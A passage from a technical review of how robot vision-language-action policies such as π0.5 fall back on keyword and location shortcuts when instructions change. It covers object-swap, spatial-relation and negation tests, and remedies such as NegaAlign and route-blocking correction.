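A policy with the instruction shortcut goes to where the requested object stood in training. It can therefore pass an object swap, where the instruction names a different object, without locating that object. It fails only when the objects trade places in the scene. This is keyword matching, because a word selects a stored movement regardless of what the camera shows.

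A fair test therefore needs two instructions and two layouts. The keyword policy gets two of the four combinations right, and so does a policy that always goes left. Only a policy that uses both the words and the image gets all four right.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* separates this habit from the vision shortcut by recording where the gripper first closes. In five LIBERO-Object scenes, the researchers asked for an object that was not in its usual place. They counted how often each model went to the location from the scene's original task and how often it went to the requested object's usual place.

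| Model | Episodes | Place of the scene's original task | Requested object's place in training | Requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

In the remaining episodes, the gripper closed somewhere else. The six models together reached the requested object in 2 of 1,000 episodes. The first three failed because they mostly ignored the new request, and the other three failed because they responded to its keyword.

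For π0.5, this conflicts with the results of Jiang and colleagues, whose version kept reaching for the original object. The choice of scenes may explain part of the difference. The requested objects in LIBERO-Object had only two places between them in training, so the place a policy associates with a keyword is sometimes where the original object stands. That can't be the whole explanation, because a policy following keywords should often have reached for some third object, and theirs almost never did. Different fine-tuned copies of π0.5 may have learned different shortcuts. Its success rates on LIBERO-PRO's changed requests also vary widely, from the 0.8% that Zhang and colleagues list to 29.6% in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*.

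π0.5 does have some ability to find a moved object. Its attention from the object's name to the image follows the object to its new place, which is not true of π0. The instruction can influence π0.5's actions by two routes, either through image features that have already taken in the words or directly. The researchers blocked one route at a time in 200 episodes in which the requested object had traded places with another.

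π0.5 reached the moved object 29 times with both routes open, 64 times with the direct route blocked, and never with the route through the image blocked. The keyword habit therefore comes from the direct route, which overrides what the policy can see. In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked. Ordinary tests therefore don't reveal the conflict, since the object is in the location the policy associates with the keyword.

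A correction based on this needs no retraining. At each step of generating an action, it estimates the effect of each route by blocking it, then amplifies the image route's effect and subtracts the direct route's effect. When objects in LIBERO-Object were swapped, the correction raised π0.5's success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success across the ordinary LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%.

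Strengthening the effect of the whole instruction can make a policy less likely to reach the right object. The paper compares its method with CAG, a technique from *When Vision Overrides Language* that amplifies the difference between the policy's predictions with and without the instruction. With CAG, π0.5 reached the moved alphabet soup in 5 of 50 episodes, compared with 21 without it, and mostly grasped the butter that was now in the soup's old place. A training loss that only rewards a larger response to the instruction would carry the same risk.

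### Size, distance and direction

To follow an instruction such as "reach the second tool from the left", a robot has to work out which object fits the description. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested such instructions in 14 simulated household tasks in *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark*. Their policy has the same design as π0.5 but uses Qwen3.5-4B as its vision-language model. In 700 episodes, they kept a layout from training and changed the instruction so that it specified a different target by direction, distance or size.

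They report complete successes, and also a looser measure that credits clear movement towards the right target.

| Policy, with a changed request in a training layout | Right target, loose measure | Task completed | Committed to a wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16.1% | 10.0% | 70.0% |
| Vision-language model also adapted | 17.9% | 9.6% | 68.1% |
| Pretrained on DROID, a large robot dataset | 16.6% | 8.9% | 66.0% |
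| Target marked with a dot in the image | 38.0% | 24.9% | 43.9% |

In one failed episode, the instruction specified the largest food item, an oatmeal box, but the robot reached for the bag of chips specified in the training instruction. Adapting the vision-language model made almost no difference.

In the last row, the dot comes from the simulator and is always correct, so the policy doesn't have to work out the relation. It still committed to a wrong target in 43.9% of episodes. Much of the failure must therefore come from its habit of repeating the movement associated with the scene. The rest probably comes from difficulty with language and space, since Qwen3.5-4B by itself pointed to the right target only 38.6% of the time by the strict measure.

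Changing the demonstrations helped in one task, where the requested book had always been on the same side. Chen and colleagues added movement to the start of each demonstration so that the robot began midway between the two books. The share of wrong targets fell from 79.7% to 43.5%, but the robot completed the task no more often than before.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) looked inside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 to see which words affect their actions. They altered the instructions for 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations, for example by reversing "left" and "right", substituting a synonym or naming an object absent from the scene. They then measured how the prediction error changed when they restored a single layer to its state under the original instruction. A large change means that information from the instruction at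 that layer affects the action.

Both models responded strongly to reversed directions and empty instructions, but weakly to synonyms and names of absent objects. For GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had about the same effect as using a synonym. A policy that looked for the named object should respond very differently to these two changes.

When the direction in an instruction is reversed, both the size and the sign of the effect on π0.5 are uncertain, because a fast approximation gave a positive effect and the exact calculation gave a negative one. For GR00T N1.7, the two methods agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.95.

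The study always measures error against the original demonstration, so it covers only two of the four likelihoods. It shows whether the instruction "right" makes the movement for "left" less likely, but not whether it makes the movement for "right" more likely. *LA4VLA* (2026) gives a reason not to assume that it does. The policy it examines moved to clearly different places for opposite instructions when each instruction came with its own image, but the difference largely disappeared with a different image from the same scene.

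### "Any food except the chips"

Negation exposes keyword matching because the instruction names the thing the robot should avoid. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of ten simulated scenarios that pair ordinary instructions with negated ones for the same scene. The negated instructions rule out an object, an attribute, the outcome of a comparison, a destination or a combination of these.

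After training on ordinary instructions only, π0.5 succeeded on 92.8% of ordinary instructions and 2.6% of negated ones. Its success rate was low for every kind of negation, from 7.0% for comparisons to 0.5% for attributes and zero for destinations. With a hamburger, fries and chips on the table, picking a food at random would satisfy "any food except the chips" two times out of three. A success rate this far below chance suggests that the policy treats the forbidden object's name as a request for it. The policy was therefore using the words in the instruction, unlike the policies that ignored a new object name.

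Training on demonstrations of negated instructions solved most of the problem, raising success on those instructions to 88.6%. Li and colleagues reached 88.5% without such demonstrations, using a method called NegaAlign. It adds small trainable layers to the frozen policy and uses three instructions for each recorded view, one negated ("any food except the chips"), one for an allowed alternative (the hamburger) and one for the excluded action (the chips).

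A frozen copy of the policy processes the view with the allowed instruction and with the excluded one. Its image features differ most where the choice matters, usually around the objects involved. In those regions, training makes the features under the negated instruction match those under the allowed instruction. Without this alignment, the success rate with negated instructions was only 21.4%.

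The excluded instruction does not fit the recorded behaviour, so NegaAlign comes close to training with mismatched negatives. But it uses that instruction only to decide which image features to align, and no term in the loss pushes the policy away from the excluded action. The method also adapts the policy to a given set of negated instructions, so the result doesn't show that the robot would understand "except" in a new sentence.

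On a real robot arm, the same training raised the success rate with negated instructions from 12.4% to 88.8% across five household tasks, while the success rate with ordinary instructions stayed at about 91%.

### Tests with and without wrong instructions

Nearly all of these studies test policies trained in the ordinary way. Jiang and colleagues report that π0.5 was trained by imitation with flow matching and the two world-action models with video prediction. Chen and colleagues trained their policies on correct demonstrations. Sun and colleagues used published navigation models and do not describe their training. None of them mentions a loss on mismatched instructions. The results therefore show how serious the problem is, but not whether training with wrong instructions would solve it.

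*Seeing Is Not Reaching* compares several remedies on LIBERO-PRO's changed requests, but again describes none of them as using mismatched negatives. The success rate was 29.6% for π0.5, 30.9% for APT, 34.3% with the correction to the two routes, and 37.1% for RSS, another method that requires training. Yang and colleagues trained Leap-VLA on mismatched pairs so that it would stop when the requested object was missing, not so that it would choose between two possible tasks.

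The closest comparisons come from systems in earlier sections. The table sets them beside the swap tests on ordinary policies.

| Element of the instruction | Changed in a fixed scene by | Closest comparison with and without a contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Object name | Jiang and colleagues; *LIBERO-Plus*; *Seeing Is Not Reaching* | PRTS, with a different object requested |
| Attribute | Chen and colleagues, for size; Li and colleagues, for attributes to avoid | ProGAL-VLA, with similar objects in the scene |
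| Spatial relation | Chen and colleagues; Sun and colleagues, for turns on a route | GRIF, with "in front of" |
| Word order | None found | None found |
| Negation | Li and colleagues | None found |

Policies trained with the contrastive loss did better in all three comparisons. However, the PRTS policy trained without the loss also went without other training, and in each comparison, policies may have been able to succeed just by matching keywords in the instruction.

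Word order is the largest gap in testing, even though image-text models have been tested on it since ARO in 2022. One difficulty is that both tasks must be possible from the same starting position. The red and blue blocks meet this condition, and the robot's first reach shows which instruction it is following. "Move the cup from left to right" and its reverse don't meet it, because the cup can only start on one side, so a policy could infer the task from the image alone. Running the block test on two copies of a policy, one trained with swapped instructions as negatives and one without, would measure what the negatives contribute. The test would also have to swap the blocks' positions between trials so that neither copy could pass by memorizing where each block usually is.
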